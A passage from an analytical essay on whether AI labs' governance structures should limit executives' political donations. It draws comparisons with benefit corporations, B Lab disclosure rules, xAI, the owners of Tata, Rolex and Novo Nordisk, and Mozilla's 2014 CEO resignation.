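- Did the company contribute money, staff time, premises or confidential information?
- Does the recipient work on laws that affect the company?
- Did the donor give the company or its mission as a reason?
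- Does the donor represent the company in politics as part of the job?
- Did the giving begin or change when the company's interests did?

If the answer to the first question is yes, the activity is at least partly the company's own. The other questions are matters of degree. Brockman's gifts to MAGA Inc. and Leading the Future came from the same account, but the gift to Leading the Future is harder to defend as private because only that group works mainly on AI policy.

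Brockman's defense to WIRED, that his donations served OpenAI's mission, makes the line harder to draw. The money was his, and people often explain their politics through their work. A doctor who mentions her patients when she donates to a health reform campaign isn't donating for her hospital. But the Restatement of Employment Law, a scholarly summary that courts may choose to follow, recommends protecting off-duty beliefs only if the employee leaves the employer and its business out of them. Even then, Volokh notes, it would let the employer act on a reasonable belief that the speech had harmed its reputation. A donor who cites the company's mission has brought the employer in himself, so he can't object when the directors, who have a legal duty to that mission, ask whether he has described it correctly.

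Chris Lehane, OpenAI's global affairs chief, had a disputed role in forming Leading the Future, but it involved advice, not money. OpenAI lets employees give such advice in a personal capacity, and nothing shows that he was paid for it or used company property. If he talked to Brockman on a Sunday from his own phone, he would meet New York's conditions on hours, premises and equipment. Those conditions suit factory work better than a strategist's job. A political group would value Lehane for the skill and contacts that OpenAI pays him to use, and he cannot forget what he knows of the company's plans. His job also makes him one of the people Volokh would let an employer restrict. Because he runs OpenAI's politics, it is very hard to treat his advice on the company's regulation as private.

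Wealth in company stock is a weaker sign that a gift is company politics. Most founders own little else, so a rule that treated every gift from such a fortune as company politics would leave them no private politics. Stock does give the donor a large financial stake in the outcome. If a founder owns $20 billion of his lab's shares, a $25 million gift pays for itself if it raises the lab's value by an eighth of 1 percent. The policies the gift supports can help show the donor's motive. A founder who supports rules that would cost his company money is probably following conviction, while one who opposes them may be following conviction, profit or both. Even this test can mislead, because strict rules may help a company if they hurt its competitors more, as critics of Anthropic argue they would.

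A spouse's gift looks the most private, because election law treats husband and wife as separate donors and a spouse who doesn't work for the company has no obligations to it. Anna Brockman may hold her views more strongly than her husband does. But the couple gave equal amounts to the same two super PACs, and his June message to staff counted their gifts to Leading the Future as one sum. If a company limited only the executive's half, the couple could give the whole amount in her name. If it punished him for a gift she made independently, it would be controlling the politics of someone who never agreed to its rules. A workable compromise would count gifts from a couple's shared money toward the executive's limit and ignore the rest. Researchers haven't solved the problem either, and Bonica left spouses' donations out of his totals.

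These cases explain why Bruce Freed, who runs the Center for Political Accountability, wants boards to examine executives' personal giving when it overlaps with the company's business or its regulation. A board can review a gift without forbidding it, so defenders of private politics could accept such reviews, provided the board asks only the company's most senior people and keeps no files on everyone else.

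### Limits that a leader accepts

The free-expression argument is mostly about rules that an employer imposes, and it is much weaker against limits that a leader accepts. A candidate for president of an AI lab has a lawyer, can bargain over the terms and can afford to turn down the job. If the limit applies only to the top few officers, research engineers can still give to any super PAC they like, including one that opposes the lab's president.

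Other occupations already come with less political privacy. Furnas, LaPira and Brock, in *Conflating Lobbying and PACs*, point out that Congress makes registered lobbyists report their own campaign contributions, and pay-to-play rules restrict donations by some employees of financial firms. Furnas and his coauthors complain that even the lobbyists' disclosures do not show whether a gift expresses the lobbyist's own preferences or is itself a form of lobbying.

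New York's statute lets an employer limit an employee's off-duty activities through an individual contract for professional services, if the services are unique enough to justify it. California's Sections 1101 and 1102 contain no such exception, and the state does not generally let a private agreement override a law made for a public reason. A contract requiring a lab president to stop donating might therefore be void even if he signed it willingly. A pledge made on his own initiative would be safer, because California's law restricts only employers. Brockman's message in June came close to such a pledge, although it leaves him free to resume donating whenever he likes.

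Consent can also be nominal. If a board will promote only people who promise to stay out of politics, the promise is in effect a rule. At Anthropic, the founders are due to hold a majority of the general vote, so they would in effect be consenting to their own terms. A pledge would also deprive its signers of influence that others would keep. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, for example, are not bound by a lab's mission and could go on funding Leading the Future. A lab leader who had signed the pledge and thinks they are wrong about AI could no longer oppose them with his own money.

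## Benefit corporations: does a stated purpose change political behavior?

If a stated purpose restrained leaders' politics, benefit corporations should lobby and donate differently from ordinary companies of similar size in the same industry. No published study appears to have compared their lobbying, PAC gifts or executive donations with those of other firms, and there is little research on benefit corporations in general. *Mission Possible?*, Cianos's dissertation on how benefit corporations raise money and account for themselves, found only a handful of empirical studies of companies certified as socially responsible, and even fewer of benefit corporations.

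Most benefit corporations are too small to have much of a political record. American founders created 7,704 of them between 2010 and 2018, according to a count cited in *The Future or Fancy?* (Dorff, Hicks and Davidoff Solomon, 2020). *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations* (Dammann, 2024) lists only 19 benefit corporations that had ever been listed on a stock exchange, excluding shell companies formed to take other firms public.

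The missing study would be easy to design. A researcher could match those 19 companies with ordinary ones, compare their lobbying reports, and track their executives' political donations as Teso did. But with so few companies, the study could detect only a large difference. The nearest evidence comes from research on how seriously benefit corporations take their purpose, and on whether ordinary companies lobby for the causes they praise.

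### How firmly benefit corporations commit themselves

Dorff and his coauthors studied whether profit-seeking investors would fund companies that promise to weigh something besides profit. They identified every Delaware public benefit corporation that received investment between 2013 and 2019. These 295 companies, including the shoe company Allbirds and the insurer Lemonade, raised more than $2.5 billion in total. Ordinary venture capital firms were among the investors, and they invested at about the same stages as in other start-ups, though in slightly smaller amounts.

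Benefit corporations that sell to consumers raised more money on average than other benefit corporations. This fits the suspicion that founders choose the form partly as advertising, which critics call purpose-washing, but Dorff and colleagues considered other explanations and did not treat the pattern as proof. They concluded that investors tolerate the public purpose more than they seek it, and suspect that it will stay secondary to profit.

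If they are right, a benefit corporation will worry most about the political activity its customers can see. A president's gift to a super PAC is public and can start a boycott, as the Brockmans' gifts to MAGA Inc. helped do. Customers rarely hear about a trade association's lobbying, so a company that values its purpose mainly as a brand has less reason to restrain that lobbying.

The default rules for benefit corporations do little to stop a company from neglecting its purpose, so Dammann examined whether companies had added stronger protections to their certificates of incorporation. He read 359 certificates, comparing those of the 19 listed benefit corporations with those of ordinary companies of similar size, incorporated in the same state and listed for as long. He checked how hard each certificate was to amend, whether some shares carried extra votes, and whether the certificate limited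 stockholders' lawsuits or shielded directors from stockholder pressure.

Some benefit corporations had adopted several such protections, others had adopted none, and most fell in between. Companies were more likely to have them if their law firms had more experience with benefit corporations. Dammann concludes that weak protections may be due to inexperienced lawyers rather than insincere founders, and advises lawmakers not to tighten the rules yet.

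By these measures, OpenAI and Anthropic have made unusually firm commitments, since the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's trust can choose directors without investors' approval. But Dammann's categories don't include political spending. A company could have every protection he looked for and still let its president give $25 million to a super PAC. Some protections could even make such a gift easier. Extra votes for founders, for example, stop investors from abandoning the purpose but also from objecting to the founders' politics.

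### Whether companies lobby for what they praise

Ordinary companies often claim a public purpose without any legal duty to pursue it. In 2019, 181 chief executives signed a statement by the Business Roundtable, a lobby group for large companies, saying that corporations exist to serve workers, communities and the environment as well as shareholders. In 2018, King, Lenox and colleagues argued that a company's lobbying can affect the environment more than its own operations do, yet most ratings of corporate sustainability ignored lobbying.

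Researchers had trouble filling that gap because federal lobbying reports do not show which side a company took. *Walking the CSR Talk in Politics* (CSR stands for corporate social responsibility), by He, Henisz and colleagues, uses records from Colorado, Iowa, Nebraska, New Jersey and Wisconsin, which require organizations to declare their position on each bill they lobby. The data cover 388,083 declarations on 33,890 bills from 2015 to 2020, with repeated meetings about the same bill in the same year counted as one declaration.

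The researchers used software to sort the bills by subject, based on keywords from the ratings firm MSCI. It labeled 2,739 bills as environmental and 17,273 as social, a category that included health care, consumer finance and data privacy. They inferred each bill's direction from its sponsors' politics, counting bills by liberal legislators as advancing environmental or social causes and bills by conservative legislators as opposing them. In Nebraska, for example, a bill to require some public power districts to generate renewable electricity counted as support for renewable energy, and a bill to pause wind projects counted as opposition. A company that lobbied against the pause therefore counted as supporting renewable energy.

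He et al. measured what companies said by counting environmental and social words in annual shareholder reports, as a share of the words on all the topics they tracked. They measured board oversight by giving each company one point for each of six policies recorded by the Center for Political Accountability, such as having a board committee that reviews political spending. In a final sample of 238 large companies, they tested whether a company lobbied differently in years when it talked more about environmental and social causes.

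Companies that talked more about the environment did not lobby more for or against it. With "undecided" positions counted as mild opposition to a bill, companies that talked more about social causes lobbied for those causes less often. They were also somewhat more likely to lobby against them, though that result was weaker. The link between talk and support was more positive at companies whose boards had more oversight of political activity.

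| Positions per company per year | Average | Estimated effect of more rhetoric | Change in that effect with more board oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear support, environmental causes | 0.07 | +0.01 | +0.03* |
| Support including undecided, environmental | 0.30 | −0.06 | +0.05* |
| Clear opposition, environmental | 0.14 | −0.06 | +0.01 |
| Opposition including undecided, environmental | 0.53 | −0.02 | +0.01 |
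| Clear support, social causes | 0.37 | +0.06 | +0.01 |
| Support including undecided, social | 1.89 | −0.46* | +0.22* |
| Clear opposition, social | 0.88 | +0.11 | 0.00 |
| Opposition including undecided, social | 3.27 | +0.35 | −0.17* |

An asterisk marks a result that would arise by chance less than 5 percent of the time if there were no real effect.

The direction of these effects is more informative than their size, which is hard to judge because the draft does not explain the units of its estimates. If the estimates are for a typical difference in rhetoric (one standard deviation), more social talk goes with about 0.46 fewer supportive positions a year, a quarter of the average. If they are for the raw share of words, the same difference in rhetoric goes with almost no change.

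The social results also depend on how the researchers treated undecided positions. Companies in the sample took 8,820 positions on environmental and social bills, and about 76 percent were undecided. Lobbyists told the researchers that "undecided" usually means a company wants to slow a bill down or change part of it. That is plausible, but under that reading a company that only watched a conservative bill would count as supporting a social cause. When only clear positions are counted, neither rhetoric nor its combination with oversight had a significant effect on social lobbying. The environmental result depends less on undecided positions, since oversight was linked to more clear support, but the statistical evidence for it is weaker. The two main tables test 56 relationships that involve rhetoric or the board, and nine were significant, compared with about three expected by chance.

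The measures of direction and rhetoric are rough too. A conservative legislator can sponsor a bill that improves access to health care, and the method would count it as opposed to that cause. A company that warns investors about the cost of climate rules in its annual report uses many of the same words as one that welcomes them. He and colleagues do not claim to have found a cause, and they note that shareholder pressure could lead a company to change its reports, board policies and lobbying at the same time. Their sample covers only large listed companies that lobbied in five states. The paper is still a draft, and no journal appears to have published it.

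Even so, the finding on oversight is the most useful one for AI labs. Oversight predicted which side a company took only in combination with what the company said, which suggests that directors who review political activity hold managers to the company's own statements. At OpenAI, such directors could compare the company's lobbying with its June policy agenda.

The role of directors' backgrounds was less clear. Boards with experience in many industries were linked to more opposition to environmental causes, but the link was weaker where they also had oversight policies. The researchers suggest that such directors may disagree with one another and need formal rules before they can supervise politics together. Anthropic's trust-appointed directors and OpenAI's board may face the same difficulty without such rules.

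In 2020, 98 of the 238 companies had a public policy that directors regularly oversee political activity, but only 20 had a board committee that had to approve political spending. The study therefore provides much more evidence about review than about approval. All six policies also concern the company's political activity, so they don't show how a board would treat a president's private gift.

Alberto Alemanno, a law professor at HEC Paris, reached a harsher conclusion. According to HEC Paris' *Most Firms Say 'Sustainability', But Lobby Against It*, he found no alignment between lobbying and sustainability goals at 82 percent of the firms he analyzed. Some of these firms may not have lobbied against their goals, since a firm that lobbied only on taxes would also show no alignment. He also found that most frameworks for rating companies still leave out political conduct, as King and Lenox's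 group had complained years before.

All this research is about lobbying, which is a poor guide to donations. Furnas and colleagues found little overlap between the organizations that lobby and those that spend on campaigns. A lab could lobby in line with its mission while its leaders gave to groups that oppose its positions.

### B Lab's rule on political disclosure

Some companies accept outside rules on politics in return for a label. B Lab, a nonprofit, certifies companies as "B Corps" if they meet its social and environmental standards. Certification is separate from the legal form, so a benefit corporation does not need to be certified. Dammann treated certification as another sign of commitment and found that publicly traded benefit corporations varied in how they used such signs.

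B Lab's new standards require companies to disclose their lobbying and political contributions. The rule applies to larger companies first and will eventually apply to all, according to B Lab's *Responsible Lobbying for B Corps* (2025). Under B Lab's *How to report on your lobbying positions and political contributions*, a company must publish a yearly report that gives the value and recipient of its political contributions, including gifts in kind such as staff time, and summarizes its important lobbying positions. Its highest governing body, usually the board, or a committee of that body must review and approve the report. Large companies need a report before their first audit, while smaller companies have until their third year. A company that does not lobby can publish a statement saying so instead.

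The definition of lobbying is wider than the one in federal law. It includes attempts to influence government decisions by changing public opinion, so it would cover an advertising campaign about AI safety laws. It also covers lobbying through other organizations. A company that provides major funding to a group must report the positions it takes through that group. If the group's positions undermine the company's own lobbying policy, the company must publish both positions, describe how it is trying to change the group's position, and state when it would stop working with the group.

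Under this rule Anthropic would have to report its positions and its connection to Public First Action. The $40 million might not count as a political contribution, because B Lab defines those as gifts to parties, elected officials and candidates. The rule would have been more awkward for OpenAI if Nathan Leamer was right that the company funded Build American AI, the nonprofit linked to Leading the Future, because OpenAI would have had to explain publicly where it disagreed with the group. OpenAI denies giving the group anything.

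The rule covers the company's contributions, not executives' personal gifts, and B Lab's guidance does not mention donations that leaders make with their own money. The Brockmans' $50 million would not have appeared in an OpenAI report. The rule does mention staff time, so if an executive worked for a candidate during office hours with the company's approval, the company would arguably have made a contribution and would have to report it.

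The rule also does not limit what a company may give. The board approves the report but not each gift, and a company that discloses a large donation to a party has complied. B Lab suggests that companies explain any internal limits, such as a ban on donations to parties, but does not require them to adopt any. A company that breaks the rule risks losing its certification, which matters more to a clothing brand than to a lab that sells to governments and software firms.

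Results from He and Henisz give some reason to expect that board review will bring companies' lobbying closer to their stated values. B Lab's version also puts positions and contributions in one public document, where employees and reporters can compare them with the company's purpose. But the standard is too new for anyone to have measured its effect.

### How xAI gave up its benefit status

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was also a benefit corporation for a while, and its owner is the country's largest political donor. Nevada's business registry, SilverFlume (2023), dates the company to March 9, 2023. Peterson, in *Musk's xAI Incorporates as Benefit Corporation With 'Positive Impact' Goal*, later reported that Musk had chosen the form that OpenAI and Anthropic were associated with.

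xAI's stated purpose was even broader than OpenAI's. According to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*, it was to have a "material positive impact on society and the environment" overall. It didn't mention AI or safety. Nevada's reporting rules, on the other hand, are stricter than Delaware's. They require a yearly outside assessment and a published report, whereas Delaware requires only a statement to stockholders every two years.

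Musk's xAI gave up its benefit corporation status after little more than a year. MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*, relaying a CNBC report based on state records, dates the change to May 2024, when Musk was in a legal fight with OpenAI. The change was not widely known until 2025. In February 2026, Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, bought xAI at a reported value of about $250 billion (TIME, 2026).

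Musk spent $290 million to support Trump in 2024. In May 2025 he said he would do "a lot less" political spending, though he left open the possibility of returning if he saw a reason. *Elon Musk Wasted Nearly Half a Billion Dollars on Major Midterm Defeats* (Mesa, 2026) reports that he then gave $445.6 million to Republican causes by October 14, 2026, including money from a nonprofit he controls. *Elon Musk Gave Record $486 Million to Super PACs* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes a Bloomberg total that adds $41 million from the last days of the campaign. *Elon Musk donó más de 500 millones de dólares en las elecciones* (14ymedio, 2026) puts the total above $500 million. He was the largest donor of the midterms by all three counts, and even the lowest is almost nine times what the Brockmans gave in 2025.

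Musk's political donations after xAI dropped its benefit status would probably have been just as lawful if the company had kept it. The benefit duty applied to how xAI's directors ran the company, and his political money came from a fortune built mostly on other businesses. His political interests also went far beyond AI. Mesa reports that he put more than $200 million into the Senate race in Texas, where the Republican candidate lost.

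The xAI case is better evidence of how easily a company can drop a purpose that nobody outside it protects. OpenAI needs the Foundation's approval to change its mission, and Anthropic needs its trust's directors and its founders to agree. No charity, trust or public official is known to have had a say at xAI, and the strict reporting rules ended when the company gave up its benefit corporation status.

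During the 2026 trial of his suit against OpenAI, Musk told a lawyer that running an AI company for profit created some safety risk, and agreed that this applied to xAI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*. By then xAI had been without its benefit corporation status for about two years.

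## Foundation-owned firms: do charitable owners restrain political spending?

A firm controlled by a charitable foundation cannot drop its purpose as easily as xAI did, because the foundation holds the deciding votes, has no stockholders of its own to please and must follow a purpose that its founder wrote. Such an owner seems likelier than most to object when managers spend on politics for the firm's benefit, but the owners of Tata, Rolex and Novo Nordisk, three of the best-known foundation-owned firms, are not known to have objected when those firms gave to politicians or lobbied them in 2024 or 2025.

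### How control runs from the foundation to the firm

Thomsen (2012) explains in *What Do We Know (and Not Know) about Industrial Foundations?* that a founder who gives a firm's controlling shares to a foundation cannot take them back. The foundation has no owners or members who could claim its wealth. The founder's deed sets the foundation's purpose and how its board members are chosen, who often choose their own successors.

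If the firm is listed on a stock exchange, the foundation usually keeps shares that carry more votes than those sold to the public. This lets the foundation elect the firm's directors, who choose the chief executive.

Foundation ownership matters more to Denmark's economy than to any other country's, as far as researchers know. Thomsen (2026), in *Hvad viser forskningen om den danske fondsmodel som ejerform?*, a research review for the Carlsberg Foundation's 150th anniversary, estimates that foundation-owned firms make up more than half the value of the Danish stock market. Under Danish law, according to Ørberg, Lilja and Hansen (2024) in *Denmark Legal Environment for Philanthropy in Europe 2024*, a foundation's board may act only in the foundation's interest and in line with its deed, and it must involve itself in the companies it controls.

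The law also partly separates the two boards. *The Charters of Industrial Foundations* (Thomsen and Degn, 2014) notes that the foundation's chair may not be an executive of a company it controls, and that the company's executives may not appoint the foundation's directors. National guidelines recommend that most of the foundation's directors hold no post at the company. OpenAI's nearly identical boards would fall well short of that recommendation.

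The Danish Business Authority, a government agency, checks that each foundation obeys the law and its deed, and can remove directors who do not. But Thomsen's 2012 survey found that such supervisors can almost never challenge a bad business decision, and people who benefit from a foundation's grants normally can't sue it. The authority would have little reason to look into a firm's political donation unless it broke the law or the deed.

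Ørberg and colleagues report that Danish civil and tax law do not themselves restrict a foundation's lobbying or involvement with political parties. A Danish foundation therefore has more political freedom than the OpenAI Foundation, which may not take part in any election campaign.

Any restraint would have to come from the foundation's deed. Thomsen and Degn read the deeds of 118 Danish foundations and sorted the provisions into 24 kinds, such as whether the foundation may sell the firm, help its employees or support the founder's family. None of the 24 concerns political activity. Thomsen and Degn were mainly interested in how closely each deed tied the foundation to its company, so they may have left out an occasional clause on politics, but a common one would probably have had its own category.

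The A.P. Møller foundation, which controls the shipping company Maersk, has the deed that comes closest to politics. Its purposes include supporting the Danish cause in South Jutland, on the German border, and cooperation among the Nordic countries. The foundation is meant to support these causes, but they don't limit what Maersk's executives may do.

### What researchers have measured

Foundation ownership seems to affect how a firm behaves. *Industrial foundations as long-term owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) compared 394 foundation-owned firms in Denmark with other Danish firms from 2003 to 2012. The foundation-owned firms borrowed less, changed owners and managers less often, and survived longer. Thomsen's 2026 review also describes a study of Denmark's 2002 parental leave reform, which found that employees' leave then rose by 1.3 to 2 weeks more at foundation-owned firms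 than at comparable family firms.

The research closest to the question of political conduct is on sustainability ratings, most of which leave out lobbying. Schroeder and Thomsen's *Foundation Ownership and Sustainability*, an early version of a study published in 2025, matched 57 listed firms controlled by foundations with firms of similar size in the same industry. The foundation-owned firms scored higher than family firms and no worse than investor-owned ones. In the 2025 version, they scored higher than the control groups, particularly on environmental and social measures.

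None of this research covers donations or lobbying. Thomsen's 2026 review covers profits, growth, stability, employees, creditors and sustainability, but not politics. *Research Papers*, the Copenhagen-based Center for Corporate Governance's list of its work on these firms since 2012, contains no title on the subject. The field is small. By Thomsen's count, it has less than 1 percent as many academic references as research on other kinds of owner. The foundations behind Carlsberg and Novo Nordisk help fund it. There is no sign that they discouraged research on politics, though they have little reason to request it.

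A study of this question could start with the firms that Schroeder and Thomsen matched. They paired foundation-owned Carlsberg, for example, with Heineken, a family-controlled brewer of similar standing. Both have an interest in alcohol taxes and advertising rules, so comparing their lobbying could show whether a charitable owner makes a difference.

### Tata's gifts to political parties

The Tata Group is an Indian conglomerate that makes steel, cars and software. Charitable trusts founded by members of the Tata family own about two-thirds of its holding company, Tata Sons. Tata companies make political gifts through the Progressive Electoral Trust, one of India's electoral trusts, which collect donations and pass them on to parties. These trusts must report to the Election Commission both the donations they receive and the payments they make to parties, according to the Association for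 Democratic Reforms (ADR), which monitors money in Indian politics.

In the financial year 2024–25, which included a general election, the Progressive Electoral Trust received 9.15 billion rupees (roughly $108 million). NDTV reported that all of it came from 15 Tata companies, led by Tata Sons with 3.08 billion rupees. About 83 percent went to the governing Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) and about 8 percent to the opposition Congress party, according to The News Minute's *From Tata and MEIL to Vedanta, corporates dominate BJP’s Rs 6,000 crore*. The election result was much less lopsided, with the BJP winning 44 percent of the seats and Congress 18 percent.

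The News Minute also cited a report by the news site Scroll that the money arrived weeks after the cabinet had approved two Tata semiconductor plants. The timing looks bad, but it doesn't prove a bargain, because an election was due that spring anyway and a group of Tata's size nearly always has some decision pending with the government.

Thomsen's 2012 survey tentatively classed the Tata trusts as charities that happen to own a business. Their charitable purpose covers how they use their dividends, but it gives Tata Sons no guidance on political parties. Still, the trusts had a financial reason to object. They owned two-thirds of Tata Sons, so they in effect bore about 2 billion rupees of its political gift, money that could have gone to charity. The trusts are not known to have objected publicly, and the gifts went ahead.

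The trusts may have left political donations to managers. Thomsen studied the group in 2011 and found a high level of "managerial distance," meaning that the trusts and the companies were run separately. He and the legal scholar Henry Hansmann found that foundation-owned firms in Denmark tend to be more profitable when they have some managerial distance. This distance also makes a charitable owner less likely to review a donation.

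### Rolex and the Swiss tariff

The Hans Wilsdorf Foundation in Geneva owns Rolex. The company was known for staying out of politics, according to *Jean-Frédéric Dufour in D.C*, an article in Coronet, a magazine that covers the brand. That changed in 2025, after President Trump put a 39 percent tariff on Swiss imports.

In September 2025, Rolex's chief executive, Jean-Frédéric Dufour, hosted Trump at the US Open tennis tournament. Democratic Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to ask whether the invitation was a bid for tariff relief. In his reply, which her office published in *Rolex Admits to Warren* (2025), Dufour wrote that Trump had jokingly asked whether he would have been invited without the tariffs, and that everyone laughed and went back to the tennis. Coronet reported that Dufour did not bring up tariffs.

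In November Dufour and several other Swiss executives met Trump at the White House. No Rolex chief executive had been there since 1977. Trump accepted a Rolex desk clock and a one-kilogram gold bar as donations to his presidential library. In a letter, Dufour called the clock "a gift to the people of the United States." According to Coronet's *In Tariff Talks, Rolex Finds New Publicity*, he probably chose those words because Swiss law forbids bribing foreign officials.

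Later that month the United States agreed to cut the tariff to 15 percent. In January 2026 another Democratic senator, Ron Wyden, asked the US trade representative whether the presents had broken the law on gifts to officials (Bloomberg, *Rolex, Gold Given to Trump Before Swiss Deal Queried by Senator*, 2026). The Swiss government was negotiating at the same time, so it is hard to know how much the clock influenced the tariff cut.

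The foundation that owns Rolex publishes little about itself and is not known to have commented on the invitation or the clock. It had a reason to welcome them, because a lower tariff means higher profits at the company that funds its grants. Rolex became more politically active in 2025, once a tariff threatened its American sales, so its earlier reserve was probably a commercial habit and not a rule set by the foundation.

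### Novo Nordisk's foundation replaces the board

The Novo Nordisk Foundation has shown that a charitable owner can act forcefully. It controls 77 percent of the votes at Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of the weight-loss drug Wegovy, through a holding company. In October 2025, the company announced that its board and the foundation could not agree on new directors (Novo Nordisk, 2025). The board wanted to add a few people with new skills and keep some continuity, while the foundation wanted a larger change.

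The foundation won, and seven directors, including the chair, Helge Lund, left at a special meeting on November 14. The only remaining directors were Kasim Kutay, who runs the holding company, and those elected by employees. Shareholders then elected the foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, to chair Novo Nordisk's board as well. An investor quoted by Fortune (2025) could not recall a shake-up this large at a company of that size in nearly 20 years.

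Bloomberg's *Novo Chairman to Step Down in Board Rift Over Pace of Change* (2025) traced the dispute to business problems, namely a slump in Novo Nordisk's share price and its loss of ground to its American rival Eli Lilly. Sørensen, the company's chief executive until 2016, told investors that the foundation did not want to be so closely involved for long, according to BioSpace. The foundation treated intervention as an emergency measure even though it had overwhelming control of the company.

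Novo Nordisk was also politically active at the time. It had long lobbied for Medicare, the American health program for older people, to cover obesity drugs. On November 6, eight days before the special meeting, its new chief executive, Mike Doustdar, appeared with Trump at the White House to announce lower prices in return for wider coverage. The foundation is not known to have objected to this political activity, and nothing suggests that the new board was meant to change it.

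The foundation's deed gives it some basis to object. As Thomsen and Degn summarize it, the foundation must provide a stable base for the company's business and research, support medical science, and ensure the company follows the group's vision and values. But a campaign for Medicare coverage served both the foundation's purpose and its finances, because coverage would bring treatment to more patients and raise the company's sales.

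### Why the owners stayed out

One explanation is that a charitable purpose usually covers how a foundation spends its profits, while political activity is part of how the firm earns them. This fits Tata and Rolex, but many Danish deeds also cover the business itself. In Thomsen and Degn's sample, 64 percent made securing the company a goal of the foundation. The A.P. Møller foundation must vote its shares so that Maersk puts useful business ahead of large dividends. The founders who wrote these deeds, often decades ago, had views on how their firms should make money but apparently did not see lobbying or donations as something to regulate.

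Foundations also intervene mostly when a firm performs badly. Novo Nordisk is the most dramatic case, but Hansmann and Thomsen found a similar pattern in Denmark, where firms whose foundations had more independent boards dismissed managers faster after poor results. A political donation doesn't give the foundation's directors a number to act on, as a falling share price does, and it may raise the share price if it works.

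These owners' long horizon may also matter. An ordinary investor who dislikes a company's politics can sell the shares, but many foundations are not allowed to, so they have to deal with every future government. That could make them wary of partisan gifts that the next government might punish. It could just as easily make them content to see the firm befriend whoever is in power, as Tata and Rolex did.

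These cases are known because the political activity was public, and a foundation that quietly talked its managers out of a donation would not make the news. But the three owners had the power to object to well-publicized acts and are not known to have done so. Thomsen wrote in a 2012 survey that if firms with binding deeds turned out to behave much like other companies, there would be little hope for looser promises of social responsibility. The few cases available suggest that, in politics, these firms do behave much like other companies.

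### How far this applies to an AI lab

The OpenAI Foundation's mission is about the effects of AI, which is the company's product. A law on AI safety is therefore directly relevant to that mission, and the foundation can't argue that its purpose covers only its grants. OpenAI's agreement with California requires the foundation and the company to have the same goal, whereas only 8 percent of the deeds that Thomsen and Degn read state that they do.

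The Carlsberg Foundation is the nearest parallel. Its deed requires it to see that the brewery keeps perfecting the art of making beer, regardless of immediate profit. Any change to the deed needs the approval of the foundation's board, the Royal Danish Academy of Sciences and Letters, and the Danish Business Authority, according to the foundation's *Our charter*. The foundation could object that lobbying against a beer purity rule contradicted the deed, but the deed would be irrelevant if Carlsberg lobbied for a lower beer tax.

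An AI safety law is more like the purity rule than the beer tax, so a lab's nonprofit owner would have better grounds to question the lab's lobbying than the owners of Tata or Rolex would have to question theirs. But AI developers disagree about which laws would make AI safe, whereas brewers largely agree on what makes beer pure.

Some foundation-owned newspapers have a purpose that comes even closer to limiting politics. Thomsen mentions papers that exist to inform the public or to voice the views of a particular party, and quotes a newspaperman who said "we make money to sell newspapers not the other way round." The owner of a party newspaper could object if its editors endorsed the other side, because the paper's purpose names a side, which the missions of OpenAI and Anthropic do not.

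A lab's owner would also lack the kind of market signal that prompted Novo Nordisk's foundation to act. No market price measures how much a super PAC donation has harmed humanity, and a donation that prevents regulation might make the owner richer.

The Tata, Rolex and Novo Nordisk cases all involved company politics, so they are only indirect evidence about an executive's private political gifts. Foundation ownership may restrain those gifts more simply. A founder who gives the controlling shares to a foundation can no longer spend that fortune on elections, and the managers who follow him are employees, not owners. The restraint is incomplete, since 38 percent of the deeds in Thomsen and Degn's sample let the foundation support the founder's family, whose members may donate as they like. OpenAI put a charity in control of the company without asking its leaders to give up their own wealth,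 so the arrangement did not limit the Brockmans' donations.

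## Companies run under a nonprofit or a mission trust

Some companies resemble the AI labs more than Tata or Rolex do, because their mission covers the business itself and has become entangled with politics. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, belongs to a nonprofit, and its chief executive resigned in 2014 over a political donation. The ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's has a board whose job is to protect its social mission from its owner. The clothing company Patagonia pays its spare profits to a group that can spend them on elections.

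### Mozilla and a $1,000 donation

Brendan Eich, who invented the JavaScript programming language, co-founded the Mozilla project with Mitchell Baker. In 2008 he gave $1,000 of his own money to the campaign for Proposition 8, a ballot measure that banned same-sex marriage in California until the courts struck it down. The measure was unrelated to Mozilla's work on web browsers. The *Los Angeles Times* reported the donation in 2012, and Eich stayed in his job as a senior Mozilla executive.

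Eich's donation became a crisis only when Mozilla's board made him chief executive on March 24, 2014. According to Mozilla's *FAQ on CEO Resignation* (2014), critics raised the donation the next day, and CREDO, a mobile phone company that funds progressive causes, warned Mozilla it was planning a petition. On March 31 the dating site OkCupid asked its users to boycott Mozilla. Eich resigned on April 3.

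Three directors left around the time of Eich's appointment, but apparently not because of the donation. The Christian Science Monitor's *CEO behind Firefox steps down after furor over his political views* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that they doubted he was up to the job. Mozilla said that two of them had already planned to leave and that none objected to his beliefs.

Mozilla's published charter, the Manifesto, offered little support to either side. The ten principles in Mozilla (2007) are all about the internet: it is a public resource that must stay open, privacy and security are fundamental, and commercial profit should be balanced with public benefit. None concerns marriage, donations or the conduct of leaders. A year before the crisis, *Mozilla Manifesto Towards 1.0* (Baker, 2013) proposed a few revisions, chiefly to mention privacy and to make each principle short enough to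 tweet. Mozilla later added a pledge that people's demographic characteristics should not determine their access to the internet, but that would not have covered Eich's donation either.

Both sides still argued from the mission. In an interview quoted in Business Insider's *Under Fire For Supporting Anti-Gay Marriage Legislation, Mozilla's CEO Speaks Out*, Eich said that people at Mozilla set aside their conflicting beliefs to work on the mission, and that inclusiveness meant including people whatever they believed. During the crisis, Mozilla (2014) announced that it supported marriage equality because its mission was to make the Web more open so that humanity would be "stronger, more inclusive and more just." Days later, it explained in its FAQ that it takes no stands on issues outside the Manifesto. In about a week, Mozilla's leaders had broadened the mission to cover marriage and then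 narrowed it again. Baker, who chaired the company, had decided on the marriage statement herself and later admitted that the community should have been involved.

The board did not discipline Eich. By Mozilla's account, it never asked him to resign, and when he did, it offered him another senior post, which he declined. Baker (2014) wrote in *The Last Two Weeks*, a memo to staff and volunteers, that the overriding consideration had been Eich's freedom to honor his beliefs. Fewer than ten employees publicly called for him to resign, and none of them reported to him. At OpenAI, by contrast, most of the pressure came from staff.

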